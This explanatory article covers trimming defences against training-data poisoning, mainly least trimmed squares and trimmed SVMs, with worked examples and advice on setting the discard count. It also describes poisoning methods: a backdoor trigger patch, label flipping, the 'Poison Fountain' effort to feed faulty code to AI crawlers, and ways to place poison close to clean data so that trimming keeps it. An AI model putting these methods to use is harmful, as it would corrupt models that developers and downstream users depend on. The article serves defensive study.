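# Data trimming against poisoned training data: choosing which n − z points to keep

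## Poisoned training data and the idea of trimming

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training points so that the trained model misbehaves. Trimming is a defence that comes from robust statistics, which deals with data containing gross errors. The defender chooses the model and the points to discard together, leaving out the points that the model fits worst. If the defender discards z of the n points, they fit the final model to the remaining n − z.

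Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists attacks on live services. Spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, until it misclassified that family. Both services kept updating their models on the data they received. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it as training data.

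### Training as minimising a loss

Training a model means choosing its parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the data. Linear regression predicts a response y from a list of features x as w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are the parameters. The residual of a point is its observed response minus the model's prediction, r = y − (w·x + b). Least squares picks the w and b that minimise the average of r² over all n points. Two common variants add a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, and LASSO penalises their absolute values.

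*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) sets out the attack for regression. Before training, the attacker adds a limited number of points to the training set, with any features and any response within a permitted range, typically the range of the clean data. The defender then trains on the clean and poisoned points together. The attacker therefore faces two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is the defender's training, and the outer one is to place the poisoned points so that the resulting model has the largest possible error on clean data.

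Jagielski and colleagues also tested how poisoning could affect patients' predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used a public dataset to fit models that predict a patient's weekly dose from demographic details, genetic data and other medication. With LASSO and a poisoning rate of 20%, the predicted dose changed by about 139% or more for half the patients, and by about 359% or more for a tenth of them. With ridge regression, the median change was 151%. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a 139% change would be roughly 42 mg. Even at a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose changed by at least 75% for half the patients. No patient took these doses; the study was a simulation, and its figures show how vulnerable regression is without a defence.

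### Attacks on accuracy and attacks on chosen predictions

The warfarin attack raised the model's error for nearly every patient. Security researchers call this an availability attack, or indiscriminate poisoning, because it makes the model useless as a whole. An integrity attack leaves most predictions alone and changes a few the attacker cares about. It may target particular test cases or plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer in any input that contains it.

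A small experiment by Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compares the two kinds. On images of handwritten digits, giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90% to 83%. For the backdoor, they added a white square of three by three pixels to the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as one fixed class. This changed accuracy on clean digits by little more than one percentage point at most across the three model types they tried. Yet on this dataset and a second one of clothing images, the models assigned between 97% and 100% of test images with the square to the attacker's class. Random label flips are a weak attack (they lowered a random forest's accuracy by less than one point), so the experiment is better evidence of how visible the two kinds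 are than of how much harm either can do.

The trimming formulation was built for availability attacks. Jagielski and colleagues restrict both their attacks and their defence to this type, and NIST lists trimmed losses as a mitigation only for availability poisoning. Trimming is likely to work poorly against backdoors, because a model that has learned the trigger fits the triggered training points closely. Their losses are therefore small, and a rule that discards the points with the largest losses will keep them.

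### How far one bad point can move a fit

Seven numbers are enough to show the problem:

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 20, 21

Suppose that the first five points are clean and that an attacker inserted 20 and 21. The model predicts a single number θ for every point, and the loss is the sum of the squared residuals. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero requires the residuals to sum to zero, which happens only when θ is the mean. The mean of the clean points is 4. The mean of all seven is 61/7, or about 8.7, which is larger than every clean point.

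The attacker can do much more damage with just one of these points. The other six sum to 40, so replacing 21 with 7T − 40 moves the mean to any target T. For a mean of 100, the attacker uses 660. The attacker can move the mean arbitrarily far because squaring the residuals makes a point's pull on the fit grow in proportion to its residual.

In regression the attacker can also choose the features, which lets a single bad point control the slope. For a line through the origin, y = wx, least squares gives w = Σxy / Σx², with both sums running over the training points. If the attacker adds a point at x = X, y = cX, where c is the slope they want, the numerator grows by cX² and the denominator by X². As X increases, these two terms dominate the sums, so w approaches c. Worse, the bad point then lies almost exactly on the fitted line, so its residual is small. Statisticians call a point with such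 extreme features a leverage point.

Checking that values fall within a permitted range limits how far an attacker can shift the mean. If the defender rejects any number outside 0 to 25, a single point among seven can shift the mean by at most 25/7, about 3.6. To shift it further, the attacker needs a larger share of the data. The warfarin attack worked under such a restriction, with every feature and response confined to the interval from 0 to 1.

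### Trimmed means and the breakdown point

The trimmed mean is an old remedy for extreme values in a list of numbers. It drops the k smallest and the k largest numbers and averages the rest. In the example, k = 1 leaves 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20, whose mean is 7.6, still far too high. Setting k = 2 leaves 4, 5 and 6, whose mean of 5 is much closer to 4. But it also discards two good points, 2 and 3, only because the rule cuts equally at both ends.

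The breakdown point measures this resistance. For an estimate computed from n points, it is the smallest fraction m/n such that replacing m of the points with arbitrary values can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. The mean of seven numbers has a breakdown point of 1/7, since one replacement is enough. The trimmed mean of seven numbers with k = 2 has a breakdown point of 3/7, since it takes three replacements to move it arbitrarily far. No sensible method has a breakdown point much above one half, because once the bad points are the majority, they can't be identified as bad from the data alone.

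Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, credits the breakdown point to Hodges and Hampel and its finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber. He points out that the finite-sample definition involves no probability distribution. The replacement points are arbitrary, so the definition already covers an opponent who picks them with care.

### Least trimmed squares

Trimming a list of numbers requires sorting them to find the extremes. Points in a regression have no such order, because whether a point is extreme depends on the line it is compared with, which is not yet known. Before 1984, statisticians mostly kept the sum in least squares and replaced the square with a function that grows more slowly. Least absolute deviations uses |r| in place of r², which reduces the influence of extreme responses but leaves the fit open to leverage points, which have extreme features. Its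 breakdown point in large samples is still zero. Later estimators gave leverage points less weight. According to Rousseeuw, the ones in use broke down at a share of bad data of at most 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of coefficients, so a model with ten coefficients could not be relied on to withstand even 10% bad data.

Rousseeuw changed the sum instead. His main proposal, least median of squares, minimises the median of the squared residuals. Later in the same article he introduced least trimmed squares (LTS), which chooses the model with the lowest sum of its n − z smallest squared residuals. Each candidate model orders the points by their squared residuals, which gives the ordering that the data lacked. On the seven numbers with z = 2, LTS drops 20 and 21, both from the same end, and returns 4, the mean of the clean points.

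With the best choice of z, the breakdown point of least trimmed squares is (⌊(n − d)/2⌋ + 1)/n, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. As n grows, this approaches 50%, the highest possible value. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, takes the formula from Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy's 1987 book, *Robust Regression and Outlier Detection*. Least median of squares also approaches a 50% breakdown point, but its error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for least trimmed squares. Zuo notes that Rousseeuw himself came to prefer least trimmed squares.

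In a simulation in the 1984 article, Rousseeuw generated 30 good points around the line y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad points centred at x = 7, y = 2. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, which has the wrong sign, and three robust estimators of the time gave practically the same line. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. The largest residuals from the least-squares line belonged to good points, so an analyst who fitted that line and then deleted the worst-fitting points would have removed good points and kept the bad ones.

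Rousseeuw regarded a high breakdown point as something like a necessary condition for a good method, but said it was not sufficient. An estimate can stay within finite bounds and still be badly wrong, as 8.7 is for the seven numbers, and an error like that is enough for a competent attacker.

### Outliers from noise and outliers from an adversary

Faulty instruments and typing errors produce outliers without regard to the model. These outliers fall on both sides of the true values, so they partly cancel, and many are easy to spot. But an attacker can put points wherever they do the most harm. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) gives this as a reason why ordinary outlier removal falls short against poisoning.

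An attacker can also make the points work together by having them all pull the fit the same way, as 20 and 21 do. Adding many such points may be easy. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) observe that industrial sensors tend to come from a handful of suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities, so someone who has compromised one device can compromise many more with little extra effort. Such an attacker may do better with many mild points than with a few extreme ones, because a defender who notices the attack can discard the whole training set.

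Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, assume that the attacker can see the victim's training data. They concede that this is generally unrealistic but defend it as a worst case, and add that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same source. Jagielski and colleagues tested that substitution for regression and found that in most cases the attacks were almost as effective. Keeping the training set secret is therefore weak protection.

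An attacker who knows the data can build poison that does not look like an outlier. One attack by Jagielski and colleagues starts from random draws with the same mean and covariance as the training data, then pushes the values to the edges of the permitted range. They argue that regression methods designed for noise fail against such points, and their tests partly support this. On a dataset of house prices, under their strongest attack, Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, had an error 3.28 times that of ridge regression with no defence. This counts against Huber's loss more than against trimming, because Huber's loss does not limit the influence of leverage, a weakness Rousseeuw had pointed out decades earlier.

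A defender can remove poisoned points in two ways. Data sanitisation removes suspicious points by a separate rule and then trains as usual on the rest. Trimming chooses the points and fits the model together, which is harder, but Jagielski and colleagues explain that each task depends on the other. The defender could keep the points with the smallest residuals if the true model were known, but fitting that model requires the clean points, and the defender starts with neither.

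## Writing the defence as a choice of n − z points

Trimming treats the model and the kept set as unknowns in a single optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the model's parameters (w and b in linear regression), ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss of that model on point i, and S for the kept set. The defender's problem is then:

minimise Σ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the points i in S, by choosing both θ and S, with |S| = n − z

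Here |S| is the number of points in S. Without the condition on |S|, the best choice would be to keep nothing, since an empty set has a loss of zero. The defender sets z from the poisoning budget. For regression, Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, instead add a fixed penalty for every discarded point and choose the number of discarded points as part of the optimisation. The problem is not specific to regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, state it for any model with a loss for each training point, including neural networks.

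### Three equivalent forms

The statement above is the subset form. For a fixed S, finding the best θ is ordinary training on S. A defender with unlimited computing time could therefore train a model on each subset of n − z points and keep the model with the lowest loss. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (Pitsoulis and Zioutas, 2018) describes least trimmed squares in this way, as a collection of C(n, z) ordinary least-squares problems, where C(n, z) = n!/(z!(n − z)!) is the number of ways to pick the z points to discard.

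The 0/1 form gives each point a variable uᵢ, equal to 1 if the defender keeps the point and 0 if not:

minimise Σ uᵢℓᵢ(θ), summed over all n points, with each uᵢ equal to 0 or 1 and Σ uᵢ = n − z

This is the form to give to integer-programming software, and *M-estimation with the Trimmed l1 Penalty* (2018) gives it for a general loss. Gómez and Neto (2023), in *Outlier detection in regression*, reverse the coding, so that 1 marks a discarded point, and require at most z discards instead of exactly z. For squared residuals the two conditions give the same minimum, because dropping another point cannot raise a sum of non-negative terms. But some losses can be negative, such as the negative logarithm of a probability density, since a density can exceed 1. With such a loss, a defender who only caps the number of discards may discard fewer than z points.

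The trimmed-loss form eliminates S altogether. For a fixed θ, the best kept set consists of the n − z points with the smallest losses. If S contained a point with a larger loss than some point outside it, swapping the two would lower the sum. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) has the same rule in terms of weights: 1 for the smallest losses and 0 for the rest. Only θ is then left to choose:

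minimise T(θ), the sum of the n − z smallest of the losses ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓₙ(θ)

Wang, Guo and Ding (2021), in *Robust and Fully-Dynamic Coreset for Continuous-and-Bounded Learning (With Outliers) Problems*, define T(θ) as the lowest total loss that remains after removing z points, which is equivalent to choosing the n − z points with the lowest total loss.

The three forms have the same minimum because the defender can minimise in either order, finding the best θ for each S and then comparing the sets, or finding the best S for each θ and then comparing the models. This still holds with a penalty on large weights, since the penalty depends on θ and not on S.

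### Seven numbers worked through

Take seven numbers again, this time with the poison closer to the clean data than 20 and 21 were:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 9

The first five points are clean, with a mean of 2, and the attacker inserted the two 9s. The model is again a single number θ with squared-error loss. Fitting it to all seven points gives θ = 4, their mean.

With z = 2 there are C(7, 2) = 21 possible kept sets, but most of them cannot be optimal. For any θ, the five points nearest to it are consecutive in the sorted list, so only the three runs of five consecutive points need checking.

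| Kept set | Points discarded | Mean | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 9 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 0, 9 | 3.8 | 38.8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 9, 9 | 0, 1 | 5.4 | 45.2 |

The clean set is the best by a wide margin, so the defender keeps it and recovers the clean mean of 2. The ordinary trimmed mean, which drops one number from each end, keeps the middle set and gives 3.8. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) describes the same shortcut for any list of numbers, which is to sort them and compare only the runs of consecutive numbers. This takes a number of steps proportional to n log n.

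The trimmed-loss form gives the same answer and shows why the problem is difficult. For θ up to 4.5, the five nearest points are 0 to 4, and T(θ) = 10 + 5(θ − 2)². Between 4.5 and 5, one of the 9s replaces 0, and T(θ) = 38.8 + 5(θ − 3.8)². Above 5, the other 9 replaces 1, and T(θ) = 45.2 + 5(θ − 5.4)². T is lowest at θ = 2, rises to 46 at θ = 5, falls to 45.2 at θ = 5.4, and then keeps rising. An algorithm that started at θ = 6 and only moved downhill would stop at 5.4, with both poisoned points in the kept set. Without trimming, the sum of squares is a single parabola, so its only local minimum is the global one.

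### Why a low loss stands in for "clean"

The defender wants to keep only clean points, but cannot optimise for this directly because the data does not record which points the attacker inserted. The defender can easily compute the loss, however.

If z is at least p, some subset of n − z points is entirely clean. The defence could choose that subset, so the set it does choose must fit at least as well. In the example, a set containing a 9 could be chosen only if its error were below 10. Poison therefore stays in the kept set only if one model can closely fit both the poison and the clean points kept with it. Jagielski and colleagues accept that some attack points may survive, arguing that points close to the legitimate data do little to poison the model.

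The kept set must also be larger than the set of poisoned points. The two 9s are identical, so with z = 5 the defender would keep only those two points, with an error of zero. With z = 2, the defender keeps five points, so keeping both 9s means also keeping three clean points, and no single number fits all five closely. Jagielski and colleagues therefore require that the clean points outnumber the poisoned ones.

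Low loss is still only a proxy for being clean, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Suppose the attacker inserts two 5s instead of two 9s. The set 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 now has an error of 6.8, lower than the clean set's 10, so the defender discards 0 and 1, both clean, and gets an estimate of 3.8. The plain mean of all seven points is about 2.9, so trimming does worse than no defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that defences of this kind assume that poisoned points are outliers, and they show trimmed regression doing worse than an undefended model when the assumption fails. The attack works only if the poisoned points stay close to the clean data. With two 6s, the best set containing both has an error of 12.8, so the defender keeps the clean set.

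### Regression in full

For regression, Jagielski and colleagues minimise the usual training objective over the model and the kept set together. In the notation used here, their problem is:

minimise (1/(n − z)) Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w), with the sum over i in S, by choosing w, b and S, with |S| = n − z

Ω(w) is the penalty on large weights and λ sets its strength. With Ω = 0 the problem is least trimmed squares, since dividing by the constant n − z does not change which model is best. The ridge and LASSO penalties fit this form, as does the elastic net, which mixes the two. If an implementation sums the squared residuals instead of averaging them, λ has to be n − z times as large to give the same model.

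Jagielski and colleagues keep exactly as many points as there are clean ones, which means assuming z = p. A real defender does not know p. Statisticians who use least trimmed squares face no particular attacker and often keep three-quarters of the points, a choice that *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) describes as typical.

### Classification in full

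A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). It places the boundary so that the margin, the gap between the classes, is as wide as possible. An attacker can ruin this placement by giving a point in one class's region the label of the other.

Ding, Yang and Huang define the trimmed version in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the two classes, with n points in total. The problem is to find subsets P₁⁺ of P⁺ and P₁⁻ of P⁻ that together contain n − z points and have the widest possible margin between them. Ding and colleagues credit the idea to data trimming in robust statistics, citing Rousseeuw and Leroy's 1987 book, and give the regression defence of Jagielski and colleagues as a similar example.

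In a one-dimensional example, the negative class is at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the positive class is at 7, 8 and 9, and the attacker adds a positive point at 4. This shrinks the gap between the classes from 4 to 1. With z = 1, discarding the point at 4 restores a gap of 4, discarding the clean point at 3 gives a gap of 2, and discarding any other point leaves the gap at 1, so the best choice removes the poison. With z = 2, the defender would also discard the clean point at 3 or the one at 7, since either widens the gap to 5. These are the clean points nearest the true boundary, so a z that is too large removes some of an SVM's most informative data. The defender must also keep z smaller than the number of points in either class, because discarding a whole class would leave no margin.

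Maximising the margin also has a trimmed form, even though the margin's width is not a sum of losses over points. If the classes are labelled yᵢ = +1 and yᵢ = −1 and w is scaled to length 1, then yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the distance from point i to the boundary, negative if the point is on the wrong side. When the boundary runs through the middle of the gap, the margin is twice the smallest of these distances. For a given boundary, the defender does best to discard the z points with the smallest distances, so the defender maximises the (z + 1)-th smallest. In this respect the problem is closer to least median of squares, which also depends on a single ranked value, than to least trimmed squares.

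Ding, Yang and Huang assume that a flat boundary can separate the kept points completely, because this simplest case was enough to prove the problem hard. Real classes usually overlap, and a soft-margin SVM allows for this by adding a loss for each point that is too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, trim that loss. They multiply each point's loss by a 0/1 variable and let the defender set at most a share μ of these variables to zero. They also derive a version that ranks the points for a given classifier, from worst to best, by yᵢ times the classifier's output. The untrimmed method penalises the classifier according to the average of this product over the worst share ν of the points, where the user chooses ν. The trimmed method skips the worst share μ and averages over the rest of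 that group.

### Any other model

The same method applies to other models. The defender takes the objective that ordinary training would optimise on clean data and optimises it over both the model and the subset of n − z points to keep.

Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, apply it to generalized linear models, including linear regression, Poisson regression for counts and binomial regression for numbers of successes. A point's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to its response, so the defender keeps the n − z points whose responses are most likely under the model. Wang and colleagues include k-means clustering, where θ is a set of cluster centres and a point's loss is its squared distance to the nearest centre.

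Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two-class problems, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−yᵢθ·xᵢ)), which is large when the model assigns high probability to the wrong label. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) reports a test of the trimmed version on 2,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. Flipping the labels of 1% of the images cut the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression from 99.1% to 89.3%. The trimmed model kept 95% of the images, gave every flipped image a weight of zero, and reached 98.4%. Only 20 of the 100 discarded images had false labels, so the model also lost about 80 good ones, but its accuracy was still within one percentage point of the original 99.1%. This is a mild test, because flipped labels are easy to detect when the two digits look so different. The experiment allowed weights anywhere between 0 and 1, but this does not change the minimum.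 For a fixed θ the objective is linear in the weights, so giving each point a weight of 0 or 1 is always at least as good as using fractions.

The objective can also measure the spread of the kept points instead of summing their losses. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) covers a method that keeps the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact cloud of points. For a single variable this is the subset with the smallest variance, so on the seven numbers it selects the same set as least trimmed squares. The choice of objective determines which kinds of poison the defence can detect. In a regression problem, for example, a defender who applied this method to the features alone would miss a point with ordinary features and a false response.

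Changing the loss does not always change which points are kept. *Optimization techniques for multivariate least trimmed absolute deviation estimation* (2015) replaces squared distances with absolute ones. For the seven numbers, the best θ for each run is then its median. The three runs have total errors of 6, 10 and 13, and the clean set again has the lowest.

Anyone who takes a formula from this literature has to check the notation, because the same letters stand for different things.

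| Source | Points received | Points kept | Sign that a point is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | N | n | its index is not in the set I |
| Shen and Sanghavi | n | αn, rounded down | it is not in S |
| Gómez and Neto | m | at least h | zᵢ = 1 |
| Kanamori and colleagues | m | at least (1 − μ)m | ηᵢ = 0 |
| *M-estimation with the Trimmed l1 Penalty* | n | n − h | wᵢ = 0 |

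The letter h is the easiest to get wrong, since it can mean the number of points kept or the number discarded.

### How fast the number of subsets grows

Twenty-one subsets are few enough to check by hand. If the defender discards a tenth of the data, there are 190 subsets for n = 20, about 2.1 million for n = 50 and about 1.7 × 10¹³ for n = 100. A computer that fitted a million models a second would need about 200 days to try every subset for n = 100. For n = 200, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ subsets, which would take about 50 trillion years. A training set of 1,000 points, which is still small for machine learning, has about 6 × 10¹³⁹.

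The number of subsets grows this steeply because z rises with n. If z stayed at 2, there would be only n(n − 1)/2 subsets, or 499,500 for a thousand points, and a defender could try them all. But an attacker who controls a given share of the data sources can insert more points as the dataset grows, so z usually has to grow too. The number of subsets also depends on the share of points discarded. For n = 100, discarding 5 points gives about 75 million subsets, and discarding 20 gives about 5 × 10²⁰.

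Jagielski and colleagues reject checking every subset as too inefficient, and *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* makes the same point about the count C(n, z). But a large number of subsets does not by itself make a problem hard. A list of 100 numbers with z = 10 also has 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of 90 numbers, and sorting the list leaves only 11 runs of 90 to compare. This shortcut requires an order that stays the same for every θ, and the points in a regression have no such order.

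## Setting z from the attacker's budget

The defender must fix z before solving the problem, because discarding every point would bring the loss to zero. The data alone does not determine z, so the defender has to set it from the poisoning budget. If z is at least p, at least one possible set of n − z points is entirely clean.

If z is below p, no such set exists. Only n − p points are clean, so a kept set of n − z points must contain at least p − z poisoned ones. In the running example, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 9, a defender with z = 1 has to keep six points when only five are clean. The best choice keeps one of the 9s and gives an estimate of 3.17, compared with a clean mean of 2. The error is small only because 9 is close to the clean values. If the attacker had inserted 1,000 twice instead, z = 1 would give an estimate of about 168, while z = 2 would still give 2.

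### Counts, shares and ratios

The literature states the budget in three different units. Suppose a defender receives 1,200 points and discards 200. As a count, z is 200. As a share of the points received, z/n is 200/1,200, or 16.7%. The third unit is the ratio α of poisoned to clean points, which is 200/1,000, or 20%, if the attacker uses the whole budget. The conversions are:

share = α/(1 + α) and α = share/(1 − share)

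Jagielski and colleagues use both α and the poisoned share, which they call the poisoning rate. Their article misprints this rate as n/N, which is the clean share in their notation, but the expression α/(1 + α) printed next to it is correct. They require clean points to outnumber poisoned ones, so α is below 1 and the poisoned share is below one half.

Confusing a share with a ratio causes a larger error as the budget grows. A share of 4% corresponds to a ratio of 4.2%, but a share of 20% corresponds to a ratio of 25%. If a programmer reads a 20% share as a ratio, the software discards 200 of the 1,200 points instead of 240, and up to 40 poisoned points stay in the kept set. If the budget is not a whole number of points, it should be rounded up, because rounding down could also leave a poisoned point in the kept set.

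### What a wrong z does

The running example has 2 poisoned points. Solving it for each z from 0 to 5 shows the effect of guessing too low or too high.

| z | Best kept set | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all seven points | 4 | 80 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 3.17 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 to 3, or 1 to 4 (tied) | 1.5 or 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | any three neighbours from 0 to 4 (tied) | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
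| 5 | 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |

A defender cannot choose z by minimizing the loss, because the loss falls with each point dropped. For any non-negative loss, neither dropping a point nor refitting can raise the total. The average loss per kept point also falls here, from 11.4 through 8.5, 2, 1.25 and 0.67 to 0. Minimizing either the total or the average would give z = 5, which produces the worst estimate in the table.

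Trimming too much does little harm at first. With z = 3 or z = 4, every optimal kept set contains only clean points and the estimate stays within 1 of the truth, though which clean points remain depends on how the software happens to break ties. At z = 5 only the two 9s remain, so the estimate is 9, much further from the true value of 2 than the untrimmed mean of 4. Any attacker can cause this by inserting copies of one point.

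The kept set therefore has to be too large for the poisoned points to fill. In a regression with d coefficients, a model can pass exactly through p identical poisoned points and also through d − 1 clean ones, so the defender needs n − z to exceed p + d − 1. If the attacker may use the whole budget, so that p = z, then z can be at most (n − d)/2, rounded down. That limit is one less than the number of points in the breakdown formula for least trimmed squares. For the seven numbers, d is 1 and the limit is 3. The defender's choice of z = 4 worked only because the attacker had inserted just two points.

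Below that limit, a defender in doubt should lean towards a larger z. Setting z somewhat too large removes some clean data, which is less harmful than leaving in a poisoned point that can be as extreme as the permitted range allows.

### Estimating the rate from the training loss

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured the effects of setting z too low and too high. They objected that Jagielski and colleagues had given their trimming algorithm, TRIM, the true number of poisoned points. They poisoned three real datasets (warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices) at a ratio of 4%, then ran TRIM with assumed ratios of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%. The error on separate test data was lowest at 4% and rose on both sides. Below 4%, poison remained in the training data. Above 4%, TRIM removed clean points,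 and the remaining data no longer resembled the test data. The results are averaged over the datasets and come from a single attack, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

The usual way to choose a setting like z is to hold back part of the data and see which value predicts it best. Müller and colleagues rule this out, because a defender with only one dataset has to assume that the held-back part contains poison too. They estimate the ratio from the training loss with a method they call iTrim:

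1. Choose a maximum ratio and a number of runs, and spread that many candidate ratios evenly from zero to the maximum.
2. For each candidate, run TRIM and record the average loss of the model fitted to the kept points.
3. Take the first candidate whose loss differs from that of the candidate before it by less than a threshold t, and trim with that ratio.

The loss should fall steeply while trimming removes poison and only gently once it starts removing clean points, so a plot of loss against the assumed poisoning ratio should have a kink at the true ratio. On the warfarin data, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the assumed ratio rose to the true 4%, then hardly changed. With all variables scaled to between 0 and 1, thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well across 26 datasets, and Müller and colleagues chose 0.001.

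The average loss in the running example also has a kink, at z = 2. It falls by 3.0 and then by 6.5 as z goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and by less than 0.8 at each later step. With a threshold of 1, the rule as printed returns z = 3, not 2, because the first small change is the one from 2 to 3. The rule will generally overshoot the kink by one grid step, and it discards some clean data even when there has been no attack. This is tolerable if the grid is fine, because setting z too high does less harm than setting it too low. The article's "fraction" ε̂ is the assumed ratio of poisoned to clean points, so the algorithm keeps n/(1 + ε̂) points.

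In their main comparison, Müller and colleagues set both TRIM's assumed poisoning ratio and iTrim's maximum ratio to 14%. iTrim had the lower error throughout, and its lead was largest when the true ratio was far below 14%. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. This was a mild test, though, because the attack, Flip, copies the features of ordinary points and moves their responses to the far end of the permitted range, which gives the poison large residuals but no leverage. Huber regression kept the damage below 1% without trimming.

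An attacker can also remove the kink by using two 5s instead of the two 9s. The best sums of squares for z = 0 to 5 are then 22.9, 13.3, 6.8, 2.75, 0.67 and 0. Each drop is smaller than the one before, so the step from z = 2 to z = 3 doesn't stand out. iTrim can therefore find the amount of conspicuous poison, but a curve without a kink is no evidence that the data is clean.

### Paying a price for each discarded point

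The defender can also avoid naming a count by putting a price on discards. Each discarded point adds a fixed amount c to the objective:

minimise Σ rᵢ², summed over the kept points, + c × (number of points discarded)

For a given model, keeping point i adds rᵢ² to the objective and discarding it adds c, so the defender chooses whichever adds less. The objective is then the sum over all n points of min(rᵢ², c), which is squared loss capped at c. The best solution keeps points whose residuals are smaller than √c in absolute value and discards those whose residuals are larger. Meng and colleagues study this version of least trimmed squares with a ridge penalty added. They halve the squared residuals and write μ for the amount added per discarded point, so their threshold is √(2μ) and c here equals 2μ.

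With a penalty of c for each discarded point, the best z for the seven numbers is the one that minimizes the error in the table above plus cz. At c = 20, the total is 80 for discarding nothing, 70.8 for discarding one point, 50 for two and 65 for three. Discarding two is best whenever c is between 5 and 35, and above 35 the defender keeps everything. The defender discards three points when c is between 3 and 5, four when it is between 2 and 3, and five when it is below 2, which leaves only the two 9s to determine the fit.

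No value of the per-point penalty makes the defender discard exactly one point. Discarding one point beats discarding none only if the penalty is below 29.2, and beats discarding two only if it is above 40.8. Removing the first 9 achieves less than removing the second, so any penalty low enough to justify removing one justifies removing both. The two forms are therefore not fully interchangeable. Every solution of the penalized problem also solves the fixed-count problem for the number of points it discards, but some counts can't be produced by any value of the penalty.

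A penalty for each discarded point lets the number of discards adapt to the data. Suppose there is no attack and the defender receives only 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a penalty of 20, the defender keeps all five points and gets the right mean, 2, because discarding a point would reduce the sum of squared distances from the mean by at most 5. With z fixed at 2, the defender discards two clean points and may estimate the mean as 1, 2 or 3.

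Setting a penalty c for each discarded point still requires an assumption, but about the size of the noise instead of the number of poisoned points. The penalty is in squared units of the response, so a defender who believes that clean residuals seldom exceed 4 would set c to 16. An attacker who guesses c can place points with residuals just under √c, and they will stay in the kept set. An attacker can also defeat any penalty by outnumbering the clean points. With k copies of 9 in the data, keeping the five clean points gives a total of 10 + kc and keeping only the 9s gives 5c, so from k = 5 onwards keeping the 9s gives the smaller total whatever c is.

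A defender who checks only that each discarded residual exceeds √c may have the wrong solution. With a penalty of c = 40 per discarded point, the threshold is about 6.3. The 9s lie 7 away from the clean mean, so discarding them passes the check. But the objective, which the defender wants to minimize, is 90 with the 9s discarded and 80 with all seven points kept.

### Who can add data, and at what cost

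To justify a value of z, the defender has to look at how the data was collected. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* assumes that poisoning is expensive, so the attacker can poison at most z points, or a small fixed fraction of the data. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely considered poisoning rates above 20%. They explain this with two examples. Someone attacking a crowdsourcing project controls only a small part of the participants, and someone attacking a network monitor controls only a small part of the traffic.

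These arguments hold only where the system limits what one party can contribute. That limit can be worked out for the warfarin data. Müller and colleagues report that the data came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, or roughly 97 of about 5,700 patient records. A defender protecting against one corrupt contributor would start with a z of about 97. But the corrupt contributor may be a large hospital, so it is safer to set z to the size of the largest contribution, or to the total of the k largest if k contributors might be corrupt. Capping the number of records accepted from each contributor lowers z directly.

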